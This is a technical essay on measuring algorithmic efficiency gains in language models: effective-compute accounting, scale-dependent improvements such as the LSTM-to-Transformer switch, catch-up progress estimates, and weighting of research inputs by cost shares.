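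This result is below 22-fold, even though their families include LLaMA 3.1, because the measured rate of progress is slower. The slopes are almost the same. By Ho and colleagues' conversion formula, LLaMA 3.1's slope of 0.12 on the index equals 3.69 × 0.12 = 0.44 on the log horizon, compared with 0.454. Index growth of 0.55 units a year converts to 2.03 log units of horizon, while METR's long-run trend, a doubling every seven months from 2019 to 2025, is only 1.19. Dividing by the slopes gives effective compute growth of 4.6 log units in the first case and 2.6 in the second. The choice of capability measure and period thus changed the answer about as much as the choice of slope did in the first table.

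Whitfill and colleagues warn against generalising from two families and describe distillation in both as minimal. But Ho and colleagues included Qwen 2.5 only when they allowed distilled models, so the families may not be clean examples of a shared recipe.

The best-known estimate comes from an older paper by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), *Algorithmic progress in language models*, which covers 231 models from 2012 to 2023. They started from the Chinchilla formula and replaced parameters and training tokens with "effective" quantities that grow at a constant rate over time, even when the actual quantities stay fixed. Since compute is proportional to parameters times tokens, the growth rate of efficiency is the sum of the two rates. They estimated that the compute needed for a given prediction error halved every 8.4 months (95 percent interval 4.5 to 14.3 months). That equals 2.7-fold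 growth in efficiency a year (interval 1.8 to 6.3), which later work usually rounds to 3.

This estimate is a historical average for pretraining, and much of the period predates ChatGPT. It excludes gains from reinforcement learning and other post-training, and it is based on error on old collections of text instead of performance on tasks. It also depends on the chosen equation. Across the ten best-fitting versions, the median halving time was 7.8 months, but the interval ran from 1.5 to 17.6 months.

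Anson Ho, the first author of the 2024 and 2025 papers, surveyed the available estimates in his February 2026 newsletter for Epoch AI. His best guess for software progress was about 10-fold a year, with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 50, though he said this judgement might change from day to day. His figure is higher than the older estimate mainly because he counts gains from post-training as well as pretraining. Anthropic has informally put the post-training gain at threefold a year, without giving its reasoning. Multiplied by a threefold gain from pretraining, that would make ninefold. Estimates of how quickly later developers catch up with a level that someone else has already reached are higher still, at 16-fold to 60-fold a year. The 60-fold figure comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*.

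There are also reasons to think 10-fold a year is too high. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so that rate would imply a nearly million-fold efficiency gain between two models whose designs look fairly similar. Ho is not sure that better data and methods that help more in large runs can explain a gain that large. A single comparison in the same newsletter gives a lower rate of 2-fold to 5-fold a year. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b (2025) used about as much training compute as GPT-3 (2020) but scored much higher on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

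Ho also reports Parker Whitfill's objection that the 2024 method assumes all developers have equally good methods at any given date, when some are clearly ahead. Whitfill argues that this could bias the estimate in either direction, and that true growth might be as much as nine times slower. If that refers to the logarithmic growth rate, the halving time would be about six years instead of eight months. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) lets developers differ and finds much less shared progress. It attributes a factor of 7.5 to industry-wide improvements, while frontier training compute grew nearly 5,000-fold. It also finds separate efficiency differences of up to 61-fold between developers.

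These estimates measure different quantities, so averaging them would mix pretraining with post-training, prediction error with benchmark scores, and an industry-wide trend with the lead of particular companies. For frontier capability in recent years, 6-fold is a reasonable central value from the index data, but 3-fold and 20-fold are both defensible with the same equation.

### Why percentages and multiples give different impressions

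A change in the slope from 0.20 to 0.12 moves compute's share from 55 to 33 percent. The result sounds fairly stable, since compute explains somewhere between a third and just over half of progress. For the same change, efficiency growth goes from 3.5-fold to 22-fold a year, which sounds as though nobody knows anything. The two statements contain the same information:

compute's share = gT / (gA + gT)

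When compute grows 4.5-fold a year, a compute share of 60 percent means efficiency grows 2.7-fold, a share of 50 percent means 4.5-fold, and a share of 40 percent means 9.5-fold. Equal drops in compute's share therefore produce increasingly large rises in the efficiency multiple. In a LessWrong post on software and hardware progress, Eli avoids confusion by giving his best guess for software both ways, as 6.3-fold growth a year or a 55 percent share, when compute grows 4.5-fold.

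The abstract of Ho and colleagues' 2024 paper reports that algorithms for language models improved much faster than computer hardware does under Moore's law, but that compute contributed more to performance. Both are possible because spending on training pushed compute up even faster than algorithms improved. Reporting only the first finding could suggest that algorithms mattered more, while reporting only the second could suggest the opposite. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives yearly growth of 5-fold for compute and 2-fold to 6-fold for efficiency. Compute's share is 70 percent if efficiency grows 2-fold and 47 percent if it grows 6-fold, so a reader cannot tell from these figures which contributed more.

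Percentages can also depend on the output measure, so anyone quoting a share has to say which scale it refers to. For 2014 to 2023, Ho and colleagues extrapolated their trend to a 22,000-fold efficiency gain, alongside roughly million-fold growth in compute. Compute's share is 58 percent on a logarithmic scale. They then calculated shares of the fall in perplexity, a measure of prediction error that does not change in proportion to log compute. Because the order of calculation affects the split on such a scale, they used Shapley values, which average each cause's contribution over every possible order. By this method, compute and data accounted for 60 to 95 percent of the improvement, depending on the pair of models compared. Between an early Transformer from 2018 and GPT-3, larger models and datasets accounted for about 93 percent.

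A share also doesn't predict what would happen if compute growth slowed. If compute explains 46 percent of progress, halving gT would slow capability growth by 23 percent, provided efficiency kept improving at the same rate. But efficiency growth may slow too, because researchers need compute for their experiments. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, experimental compute is the only input to algorithmic progress, so halving the growth of all research and training compute eventually halves the growth of the time horizon. Adding human researchers to the model reduces the slowdown only from 50 to about 45 percent. Their assumption that compute is the main bottleneck is disputed, but it can't be ruled out using the capability account, which calculates gA as a remainder and includes no information about its causes.

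### What a published estimate should report

A reader should be able to redo the subtraction, which requires gC, k and gT with an interval for each. Ho and colleagues supply the first two, but a reader has to work backwards to get the third. The reader also needs the slope to three significant figures. A value reported as 0.12 could lie between 0.115 and 0.125, and that rounding alone allows efficiency growth of 18-fold to 27-fold a year.

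The estimate should be reported with the edition of the index, the dates covered and the rule for choosing models, because choosing the most capable models gave a 6-fold estimate and choosing the most efficient gave a 9-fold one. The report should also make clear whether training compute includes post-training and synthetic data.

The safest headline figure is gA in log units, since it can be added, averaged and compared directly with gT. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses this format to compare progress in different areas, with 0.99 a year for language-model pretraining, 0.92 for image recognition and 1.17 for the algorithmic part of falling prices for running open-weight models. The yearly multiple and compute's share can follow in the same sentence. Researchers should also report the result for every slope they tried. A single interval of 1-fold to 50-fold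 hides that two LLaMA families give about 4-fold or 5-fold and the third gives about 20-fold, a difference that later researchers could investigate.

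## When better algorithms pay off only at large scale

The previous section treated algorithmic efficiency as one number, A, that multiplies compute by the same factor in small and large training runs. But some improvements, which researchers call scale-dependent, save a great deal of compute in large runs and very little in small ones. If such improvements matter, the capability account can't fully separate algorithms from compute, because part of the gain requires both.

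### A gain that needs both causes

The illustrative table below gives index scores for an old and a new algorithm, each trained with 1 unit of compute and with 16 units (four doublings).

| | 1 unit | 16 units |
|---|---|---|
| Old algorithm | 100 | 108 |
| New algorithm | 102 | 114 |

Each doubling of compute adds 2 points with the old algorithm and 3 with the new one. A developer who goes from the old algorithm with 1 unit of compute to the new algorithm with 16 units gains 14 points. Compute accounts for 8 of those points if we count the increase in compute first, and 12 if we count the change of algorithm first.

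| Order of counting | Points from compute | Points from the algorithm | Compute's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute first | 8 | 6 | 57% |
| Algorithm first | 12 | 2 | 86% |
| Average of the two | 10 | 4 | 71% |

The two orders differ by 4 points, which the developer gets only with both the new algorithm and the larger budget. If the new algorithm had added 2 points at both scales, the score with it and 16 units would be 110, and both orders would give 8 points to compute and 2 to the algorithm.

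Matching models by capability doesn't give a single answer either. The new algorithm scores 102 with 1 unit of compute, and the old one needs 2 units to match it, so the efficiency gain is twofold. With 16 units, the new algorithm scores 114, and the old one needs 128 units to match it, so the gain is eightfold. But if we start from the old algorithm's score with 16 units, which is 108, the new one needs 4 units to match it, so the gain is fourfold.

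The result of the shortcut formula, gA = (yearly growth of C) / k − gT, depends on which models are used to estimate the slope k. At the old algorithm's 2 points per doubling, a gain of 14 points equals seven doublings of effective compute. Subtracting the four doublings of actual compute leaves three, which is an eightfold efficiency gain. At the new algorithm's 3 points per doubling, the same 14 points equals only 4⅔ doublings, which leaves two-thirds of a doubling, or a 1.6-fold gain.

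The last row of the table shows Shapley values, which average each cause's contribution over every possible order of the causes. Two causes have two possible orders, three have six, and ten have more than 3.6 million. The contributions always add up to the total, and no cause gains from being listed first. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised the method in 1953 to divide a group's winnings among its members, and Ho and colleagues also used it for perplexity.

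But splitting the 4 joint points equally is only a convention, and the result depends on how finely we divide the causes. Suppose the new algorithm consists of two changes that do nothing unless a developer makes both. Counting them as separate causes lowers compute's contribution from 10 points to 9.3, even though every score stays the same. A Shapley value also doesn't predict what happens when one cause is absent. If the developer had kept to 1 unit of compute, the new algorithm would have added 2 points, not the 4 points of its Shapley value.

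All these calculations also need the old algorithm's score at large scale. Developers rarely spend a large budget on an outdated method, so researchers usually have to extrapolate that score from smaller runs.

### Experiments on small models

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues investigated which innovations explain the 22,000-fold efficiency gain that Ho and colleagues had estimated for 2012 to 2023. They began with ablations, experiments in which they undid one design choice at a time and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same prediction error.

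The test model was a Transformer with only 3.6 million parameters, and no single change made a large difference. The biggest gain in efficiency, a factor of 1.87, came from applying normalisation before each processing block instead of after it. Normalisation keeps the numbers inside the model in a stable range. A newer optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the weights during training, improved efficiency by a factor of 1.67. A better way of encoding word positions gave a factor of 1.44, and a newer activation function gave 1.17. The choice of learning-rate schedule changed efficiency by less than 5 percent.

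The savings also overlapped. When the team undid four post-2017 changes at once, the model needed 1.33 times as much compute, whereas multiplying the four separate factors gives 3.55. With the earlier switch to the Transformer included, the measured factor was 7.9 and the product was 21.7. Removing one component from a modern model measures everything it adds when the others are present, so multiplying the results counts joint gains more than once. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, where it might perform far worse than it did in a Model T.

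The size of the overlap is uncertain. The factors of 1.33 and 7.9 come from curves fitted across several model sizes. Individual training runs gave 2.7 and 5.9, and 2.7 is not far below 3.55. Either way, the combined gain was less than tenfold. Adding published estimates for mixture-of-experts designs, better data and better tokenisers (the software that splits text into tokens) raised the total to about 76-fold, far short of 22,000.

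### The switch from LSTMs to Transformers

The team then looked for improvements whose benefit grows with scale. They compared Transformers with LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), an older design that reads text one token at a time and carries a running summary forward. The Transformers had 1.6 to 29 million parameters and the LSTMs 1.6 to 20.5 million. For each design, the team fitted a scaling law with an irreducible loss of 1.9:

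L − 1.9 = constant × T^(−γ)

The exponent γ was 0.093 for the modern Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, so additional compute lowers the Transformer's reducible loss faster. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a reducible loss of 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5. A Transformer with 2017-style components had an exponent of 0.089, close to the modern Transformer's, which suggests the later component changes help about equally at every scale.

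The second scale-dependent change corrected how developers divided compute between parameters and text. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues recommended spending most additional compute on larger models, with parameters growing as T^0.73 and text only as T^0.27. The Chinchilla study later recommended increasing both at about the same rate. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the benefit by putting both recommendations into the Chinchilla formula. Their equation gives a saving of 1.2-fold at 10^20 FLOP, 3.7-fold at 1.3 × 10^22 and about 18-fold at 10^24. These figures rely on the original Chinchilla fit, which Besiroglu and colleagues later corrected, and on the assumption that developers had followed Kaplan's recommendation.

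Combining the results at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the team's estimate for the 2023 compute level, gives the following reconstruction.

| Change | Efficiency gain | Share of the gain on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352-fold | 72% |
| Kaplan to Chinchilla scaling | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| Changes that help equally at every scale | 2.6-fold | 12% |
| All changes, before rounding | 3,360-fold | 100% |

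The two scale-dependent changes account for 88 percent of the logarithmic gain. The last category includes a twofold gain from mixture-of-experts models, an estimate taken from other studies. Ho and colleagues' figure of 22,000 is 6.5 times the total. Better data, better tokenisers or many small innovations might explain the difference.

The reconstruction depends on a very long extrapolation. The largest Transformer run used about 2 × 10^17 FLOP (estimated as 6 × parameters × tokens), and *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* extends its curves to 65,000 times as much compute. If the gap between the Transformer and LSTM exponents is 25 percent smaller or larger, the total gain ranges from 485-fold to almost 36,000-fold, even when the curves are fixed to match the loss measured at 10^16 FLOP. The paper's abstract at ICML, a machine-learning conference, gives the first version's figure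 of 6,930-fold, which the current version halves.

The LSTM exponent could also be too low. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers, but the team found very little work on scaling LSTMs, so better tuning might narrow the gap. There is good evidence that the Transformer's advantage grows with scale in small models, but its size at the frontier is much less certain.

A reader commenting on *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* objected that the experiments covered only a few of the field's innovations, and listed many more from recent DeepSeek and Kimi models. One of the team replied that the study set out to explain progress only up to 2023, and that those techniques came later. The 88 percent share therefore describes progress from LSTMs to the models of 2023 and may not hold for newer methods.

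### How the reference model changes the rate of progress

Scale dependence can make algorithms appear to improve when nobody has changed them. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives the example of a world that switches from LSTMs to Transformers in 2018 and afterwards only adds compute. If the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM is ten times larger at the 2025 scale than at the 2018 scale, efficiency measured against LSTMs rises tenfold in seven years, or about 1.4-fold a year.

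Gundlach and colleagues used their results to calculate a similar case, a hypothetical series of mixture-of-experts Transformers that differ only in training compute, which grows at its historical rate. The models' efficiency rises by about 63 percent a year relative to an LSTM, but stays at twice that of an ordinary Transformer.

The estimated gain also depends on which model's compute is held fixed. By the team's published fits, a 2017-style Transformer trained with 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP would match an LSTM trained with about 1,400 times as much compute. If the LSTM is instead the one trained with 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the Transformer would match it with about 230 times less. Both figures are approximate because the fits are rounded. The reconstruction uses the first comparison, which gives the larger gain.

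Ho and colleagues' estimate for 2012 to 2023 spans the switch from LSTMs to Transformers, so growing training runs could have increased the measured efficiency gain long after the switch. The finding affects the 6-fold estimate from the capability index less, because the slope behind that estimate comes from LLaMA models. These are already Transformers, so the slope includes the Transformer's faster improvement with scale. The 6-fold estimate would be too high only if methods newer than the LLaMA families made capability rise more steeply with compute. The newest of the three LLaMA families has the flattest slope, so they show no trend toward steeper slopes, but the slopes are too uncertain to rule one out.

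### Why historical data cannot separate the two explanations

Economists faced a similar problem in explaining changes in the use of labour and machines. They wanted to measure both how easily firms substitute one for the other and whether new technology favours one of them, which they call the bias of technical change. Diamond, McFadden and Rodriguez showed in *Measurement of the Elasticity of Factor Substitution and Bias of Technical Change* (1978) that time series of output, inputs and prices cannot identify both without further assumptions.

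A simple version of the problem uses σ for the elasticity of substitution, the percentage change in the ratio of machines to labour when their relative price changes by one percent:

change in the relative price of machines = −(growth of machines per worker) / σ + bias towards machines

Suppose machines per worker grow by 3 percent and the price of using a machine falls by 3 percent relative to wages. An elasticity of 1 with no bias in technology fits these numbers. So does an elasticity of 0.5, if the greater supply of machines lowers their relative price by 6 percent while biased technology raises it by 3 percent. Another year of data doesn't help, because the bias may have changed, which adds another unknown.

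Frontier AI models present a similar problem. In year 1 of the first section's example, training compute grows by 1.4 log units and the index rises as if effective compute had grown by 2.0. One explanation is that better algorithms added 0.6 units at every scale. Another is that the algorithms did not change, but they make effective compute, measured against an older reference, grow in proportion to T^1.43, since 1.43 × 1.4 = 2.0. If training compute and effective compute keep growing at these rates, the two explanations fit every frontier model equally well.

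If training compute stopped growing for a year, the index in the example, with its slope of k = 6, would still rise by 3.6 points under the first explanation but wouldn't rise at all under the second. A government therefore can't use the residual alone to estimate how much a limit on compute would slow progress.

Analysts can resolve the ambiguity by making an assumption or by finding different data. Ho and colleagues' 2024 method assumes that algorithms improve at a constant rate at every scale. Without that assumption, an analyst needs models that depart from the frontier trend, such as small models trained with new methods. A commenter on *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* points out that Ho and colleagues' data include models of many sizes from the same years. In principle, an analyst could use those models to separate the effects of time and compute, but time and compute are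 so strongly correlated that the result is very noisy. A more direct test would be to train models of several sizes with both old and new algorithms, as Gundlach's team did, but at much larger sizes.

### Do developers find these algorithms because they are scaling?

Cunningham and colleagues accept that much past progress depended on scale, and use an extreme example to show the consequences:

C = min(A, T) × T

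Here C measures capability in units of effective compute instead of index points, and min(A, T) is the smaller of A and T. With 10 units of compute, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100. Raising A further to 1,000 adds nothing, because the training run is too small to benefit from the better algorithm.

When A is larger than T, the formula becomes C = T², so capability grows at twice the rate of compute. The standard account would subtract compute growth, gT, once and attribute the remaining half of capability growth to algorithmic progress. That progress would stop as soon as compute stopped growing, however many new algorithms researchers or AI systems discovered.

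Cunningham and colleagues also reply to this pessimistic conclusion. Developers may have found algorithms that work best at large scale because they were expanding their training runs and wanted methods to suit them. Economists call this directed technical change. A company that could not buy more chips would have a stronger reason to look for improvements to small runs, as academic researchers already do to some extent. The historical pattern could therefore reflect researchers' priorities as much as the improvements available to them.

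The reply is plausible, but Cunningham and colleagues do not test it. Researchers at the University of Chicago's XLab take a more pessimistic view in Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*. They reviewed past innovations and concluded that the largest ones required substantial compute to develop and validate. If that is generally true, researchers with a fixed amount of compute might not recognise a good large-scale algorithm even if they found one. The team also ran small experiments on several innovations. A commenter objected that they had tested the claim that innovations depend on compute only for multi-query attention, a change that reduces the Transformer's memory use. The commenter also found those results unclear.

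Neither side has shown what researchers could achieve if their compute stayed fixed for years. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* therefore treats scale dependence as only weak evidence that past rates are a poor guide to future algorithmic progress.

### Catch-up progress and frontier progress

Some estimates hold capability fixed, so they don't depend on how old algorithms perform at large scale. They start with the first model to reach a given score and measure how much less compute later models need to reach it. Researchers call this catch-up progress. Frontier progress is the contribution of better algorithms to the most capable models, and measuring it requires estimating what older methods would have achieved with today's compute.

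Catch-up can be faster for several reasons. Developers can distil a strong model into smaller ones, and most accounts omit the strong model's compute. Competitors also know that the capability is achievable, and may know which methods worked. And the first model to reach a score may have used much more compute than necessary, because its developer cared more about being first than about efficiency. If that model used five times the compute that the best methods of the time required, and those methods improve threefold in a year, a competitor using them can then reach the same score with one-fifteenth of the first model's compute.

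Scale dependence alone has the opposite effect. In the example at the start of this section, the new algorithm gives an eightfold gain at the new frontier, but only a fourfold saving when matching the old frontier's score of 108. Rapid catch-up must therefore have other causes, such as help from stronger models or inefficient first models.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) estimated catch-up progress at 16-fold to 60-fold a year for 2023 to 2025. It took capability scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks, and compute figures from Epoch AI. It then fitted a separate compute trend for each threshold on the index, much as Ho and colleagues had done in their direct comparison of similar models. The lower estimate is the median of the resulting rates, and the higher is their weighted average on a logarithmic scale, 57-fold, rounded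 to 60.

The average depends heavily on one threshold, an index score of 45, where the fitted rate was almost 30,000-fold a year. Most other thresholds gave between 9-fold and 26-fold. Leaving out the threshold at 45 and keeping the same weights lowers the average from 57-fold to about 25-fold, so the median is a better summary.

A critic argued that the result came mainly from two models, xAI's Grok 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, whose developers were widely believed to have used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods. Starting a trend with such a model makes the later improvement look larger. Grok 3 was the first model in the dataset to reach 45 points, and about a week later Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched it with much less estimated compute. A general advance in algorithms could not explain such a large drop in compute in a week.

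The study's author repeated the analysis without the two models. The average fell to 44-fold, but the median stayed at 16-fold. Three thresholds that neither model affected gave rates of 17-fold to 26-fold. The critic accepted that the original objection was wrong, but still considered the estimates too high, because later models are more likely to have been trained for the benchmarks and often use more compute when they answer. After considering other evidence, the author estimated an overall rate of 20-fold a year, with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 200.

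These rates are not a reliable substitute for gA in the capability account. If training compute grows 4.5-fold a year and the slope is Ho and colleagues' average of 0.168, efficiency growth of 16-fold a year would raise the frontier by 0.72 units a year on the original index, and growth of 60-fold would raise it by 0.94. Both exceed the measured rise of 0.55 (interval 0.45 to 0.67). But with LLaMA 3.1's slope of 0.12, the predicted rises would be 0.51 and 0.67, so frontier progress could be as fast as catch-up if the true slope is that low.

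## Weighting research inputs without market prices

The research account compares the growth of algorithmic efficiency, gA, with the growth of R, the research effort behind it. To calculate R, an analyst has to combine inputs that have no common unit.

### The research effort index

Cunningham and colleagues build research effort from human labour (L), experimental compute (E) and the compute that runs AI research assistants (K). (In earlier formulas, L and E also stood for losses and K for capital.) The growth of effort is a weighted average:

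gR = S_L × gL + S_E × gE + S_K × gK

Each S is an input's share of research spending, and the three shares add up to one. Only growth matters, so the analyst can set R to 100 in any year.

Experimental compute excludes final training runs, which belong in T. Published figures for research compute usually include compute used to generate synthetic data, so an analyst who has already counted that in T has to subtract it from E.

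### Why cost shares can replace elasticities

The correct weights are elasticities, which nobody observes. Cost shares equal them if the company buys its inputs in the cheapest combination. Suppose it wants to reach a given level of effort R and can buy any quantity Xᵢ of input i at a price pᵢ. In the cheapest combination, the last dollar spent on each input adds the same amount of research, since otherwise the company could save money by moving a dollar from one input to another. With μ as the cost of one more unit of R, this means

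pᵢ = μ × ∂R/∂Xᵢ

Multiplying both sides by Xᵢ gives the spending on input i. Dividing by total spending cancels μ:

Sᵢ = (∂R/∂Xᵢ × Xᵢ) / Σ(∂R/∂Xⱼ × Xⱼ)

Under constant returns to scale, the sum in the denominator equals R, a result known as Euler's theorem, so

Sᵢ = ∂R/∂Xᵢ × Xᵢ / R

The right-hand side is the elasticity of R with respect to input i. For example, if a company spends $2 billion on experimental compute and $1 billion on staff, one percent more compute costs $20 million and one percent more staff costs $10 million. If the last dollar is equally productive in both uses, the extra compute adds twice as much research as the extra staff, and the weights are two thirds for compute and one third for staff.

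This proof needs no market price for the output, unlike Solow's argument from income shares. Assuming constant returns is also harmless, because the analyst defines the index R. If doubling a company's staff and chips less than doubles its discoveries, perhaps because teams duplicate each other's work, the relation between R and A reflects this.

An analyst can also estimate the growth of research effort by subtracting the growth of input prices from the growth of total research spending. Suppose spending quadruples in a year, wages rise by 20 percent and the price of compute falls by 30 percent. With weights of one third for labour and two thirds for compute, input prices fall by 16 percent on average, so effort grows 4.8-fold. This method still needs cost shares to average the prices, and Cunningham and colleagues point out that no ready-made price index fits AI research.

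### Where the proof fails

The proof assumes that the company can buy as much of each input as it wants at the going price. When suppliers ration chips, the company has to stop buying compute even though another dollar of compute would add more research than another dollar of staff. In the example above, compute's cost share is 67 percent, but if additional compute is worth twice its price, its elasticity is 4 / (4 + 1) = 80 percent.

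OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a report on the company's use of AI in its own research, calls compute a gating factor for progress. It also reports that OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model in August 2026 for security reasons. Over the following week, the chips allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2 percent. Other models received 17.2 percent more, which offset about 85 percent of the fall. The researchers clearly had other uses for the chips, but this does not prove that chips were rationed, since a company that has already paid for chips will run even low-value experiments on them.

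Cunningham and colleagues argue that cost shares remain informative when companies choose inputs badly, because the shares reflect how productive each company believes its inputs are. This argument covers mistakes but not rationing, where a company may know that extra compute is worth more than its price but be unable to buy it.

Counting only cash salaries and leaving out equity pay causes an error in the other direction, making labour's share too small and compute's too large. According to the news summary *OpenAI Achieves 70% Compute Margin Breakthrough Amid Enterprise Expansion Drive*, OpenAI spent $6.7 billion on research and development in the first half of 2025 and nearly $2.5 billion on stock compensation. If a third of the $6.7 billion was cash pay and none of it was stock, adding all the stock to pay would raise labour's share from 33 to 51 percent. The true effect is smaller, because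 some of the stock went to staff outside research and the two figures may overlap. Analysts should value shares at the time of the grant, since a later rise in their price is not a cost of that year's research.

Cost also stops matching current effort when a company spends for future years. If it hires researchers a year before its new data centre opens, labour's share of its costs will exceed labour's current elasticity. For hardware the company owns, the solution is to count the cost of a year's use instead of the purchase price, as Jorgenson and Griliches did for machines.

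Accounting rules can spread the cost of computing power over several years even when the chips are rented. Epoch AI started from press reports that OpenAI had spent $3 billion on training compute in 2024 and $1 billion on research compute. The research figure was "amortized" over several years, so it included only part of the cost. Epoch AI assumed a two-year schedule and doubled the research figure, for a total of $5 billion. A three-year schedule would have made the total $6 billion. Because OpenAI rented the computing power and used it in 2024, the full cost is the right measure of that year's effort, even if the resulting knowledge lasts longer.

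Internal prices matter most for AI assistants. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's median researcher by usage was using more than $600 a day of inference (running finished models) at API prices, the rates OpenAI charges outside developers. Epoch AI considered a 50 percent margin on serving models plausible for 2024, which would put OpenAI's own cost at about $300. If a researcher costs an illustrative $2,000 per working day, the assistant accounts for 23 percent of their combined cost at API prices and 13 percent at OpenAI's own cost. The API price is closer to the true cost when the servers are full and research displaces paying customers, but if some servers would otherwise sit idle, the cost of running them is a better measure.

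A median is also a poor guide to total spending. OpenAI's researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000 a day. The top tenth of users added at least $700 to the average and the next 40 percent added at least $240, so the average was above $940.

### Evidence on shares and growth

There is little public evidence on the shares. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Cottier and others that estimated researchers' salaries at about a third of the cost of training models. That figure dates from before AI assistants used much compute.

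There is better evidence on how companies divide their research compute. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares OpenAI with two Chinese developers that disclosed their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange.

| Company | Period | Spending on research and training compute | Share in final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
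| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

Each share has a wide margin of error. Epoch AI estimated that training GPT-4.5, OpenAI's largest model of the period, took 40,000 to 100,000 chips for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The low values give a total cost of $130 million, and the high values give $1.2 billion, which is still less than a quarter of the $5 billion. MiniMax's share depends heavily on its Hailuo video models and falls to 12.2 percent without them.

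These are shares of spending, not of operations. Denain and Wu note that chips sit idle more often during experiments than during final runs because of failed jobs, debugging and waiting. If utilisation in research were half that in final runs, final runs with 10 percent of spending would account for 18 percent of operations. Spending is still the right basis for the weights, but gE should measure growth in operations.

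Excluding final runs from research effort hardly changes the weights. If labour is a third of total cost and a tenth of the compute goes to final runs, labour's share of the remaining cost is 36 percent. But a change in the final runs' share of compute directly affects gE. If total research and training compute grows 3.3-fold while that share rises from 10 to 20 percent, experimental compute grows only 2.9-fold.

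Cunningham and colleagues use an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity grows 3.3-fold a year, which means it doubles every seven months. Epoch AI more recently estimated that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after a surge in 2023. Sales add to capacity, so if they keep growing 2.5-fold a year, capacity growth will eventually settle at the same rate, and 3.3 may be too high for later years.

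Worldwide compute growth may also differ from growth at frontier companies, since OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20 to 30 percent of global AI compute, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI reports that its compute roughly tripled each year, from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to 1.9 in 2025. Those figures measure electrical power and include chips used to serve customers. Newer chips perform more operations per watt, so the number of operations probably grew faster than power use.

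Staff at frontier companies grew two- to threefold a year over similar periods. There are no public data on the share of spending that goes to AI research assistants.

### When the weights hardly matter

If labour grows 2.5-fold a year and compute 3.3-fold, in line with these estimates, their logarithmic growth rates are 0.92 and 1.19. The next table uses these rates, leaving out AI assistants for now, to show the return to research, gA/gR, for two sets of weights and two estimates of efficiency growth.

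| Weights | Growth of effort a year | Return if efficiency grows 3-fold | Return if efficiency grows 10-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour ⅓, compute ⅔ | 3.0-fold | 1.00 | 2.09 |
| Labour ⅔, compute ⅓ | 2.7-fold | 1.09 | 2.28 |

Swapping the weights changes the return by 9 percent, while switching from one estimate of efficiency growth to the other more than doubles it. The weights have little effect because gR is a weighted average of gE and gL, so it must lie between them, and they differ by only 0.28. An error in compute's share changes gR by that error times (gE − gL), so an error of 10 percentage points changes gR by 0.028.

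Cunningham and colleagues put the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration at 15 percent and roughly estimate the actual effect at 9 percent, which is too small. Their threshold assumes a return to research effort of 1, because they set efficiency growth and effort growth both at threefold a year. If efficiency instead grew tenfold a year, the threshold would fall to about 7 percent, and their conclusion would reverse.

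But their slope of 6.5 and tenfold efficiency growth don't fit together. If training compute grows 4.5-fold a year, together they imply that the index rises by 6.5 × (2.30 + 1.50) = 25 points a year, about twice the 13 points in Ho and colleagues' data. Efficiency adds k × gA index points a year, so an analyst who changes k also has to recalculate gA. With the central slope of 3.9 and its matching efficiency growth of 5.9-fold, the threshold is 1.10 / (3.9 × 1.77) = 16 percent. Lowering the slope alone, with the return still at 1, gave 26 percent.

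### When one input grows a hundredfold

The weights matter much more once AI assistants enter the index. OpenAI's July announcement, *GPT-5.6* (2026), reports that the share of research compute going to internal coding inference grew 100-fold in six months. The share must have started at 1 percent or less, since it cannot exceed 100 percent. Over the same period, token use by the company's agents grew about 22-fold. The two figures may differ because larger models needed more compute per token, or because the token count included teams outside research. OpenAI cautions that neither figure measures research progress on its own.

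The programmer Simon Willison (2026) describes a chart from OpenAI's later report in which the median researcher's daily use of agents keeps growing, from about $150 in June to roughly $600 in late August.

OpenAI did not publish the shares themselves, so this example assumes that coding inference rises from 0.1 to 10 percent of research compute in six months. It also assumes that labour and total research compute grow at the yearly rates used above, and that wages and the price of compute stay constant.

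| Input | Share of spending at the start | Share of spending at the end | Growth in six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour | 35.0% | 31.9% | 1.58-fold |
| Experimental compute | 64.9% | 61.3% | 1.64-fold |
| Coding inference | 0.065% | 6.8% | 182-fold |

Coding inference grew more than 100-fold because total research compute also grew. The return in the next table assumes that efficiency grew 1.73-fold over the six months, or threefold a year.

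| Weights | Growth of effort in six months | Return to research |
|---|---|---|
| Shares at the start | 1.62-fold | 1.14 |
| Shares at the end | 2.23-fold | 0.68 |
| Average of the two | 1.90-fold | 0.85 |
| Continuously updated shares | 1.73-fold | 1.00 |

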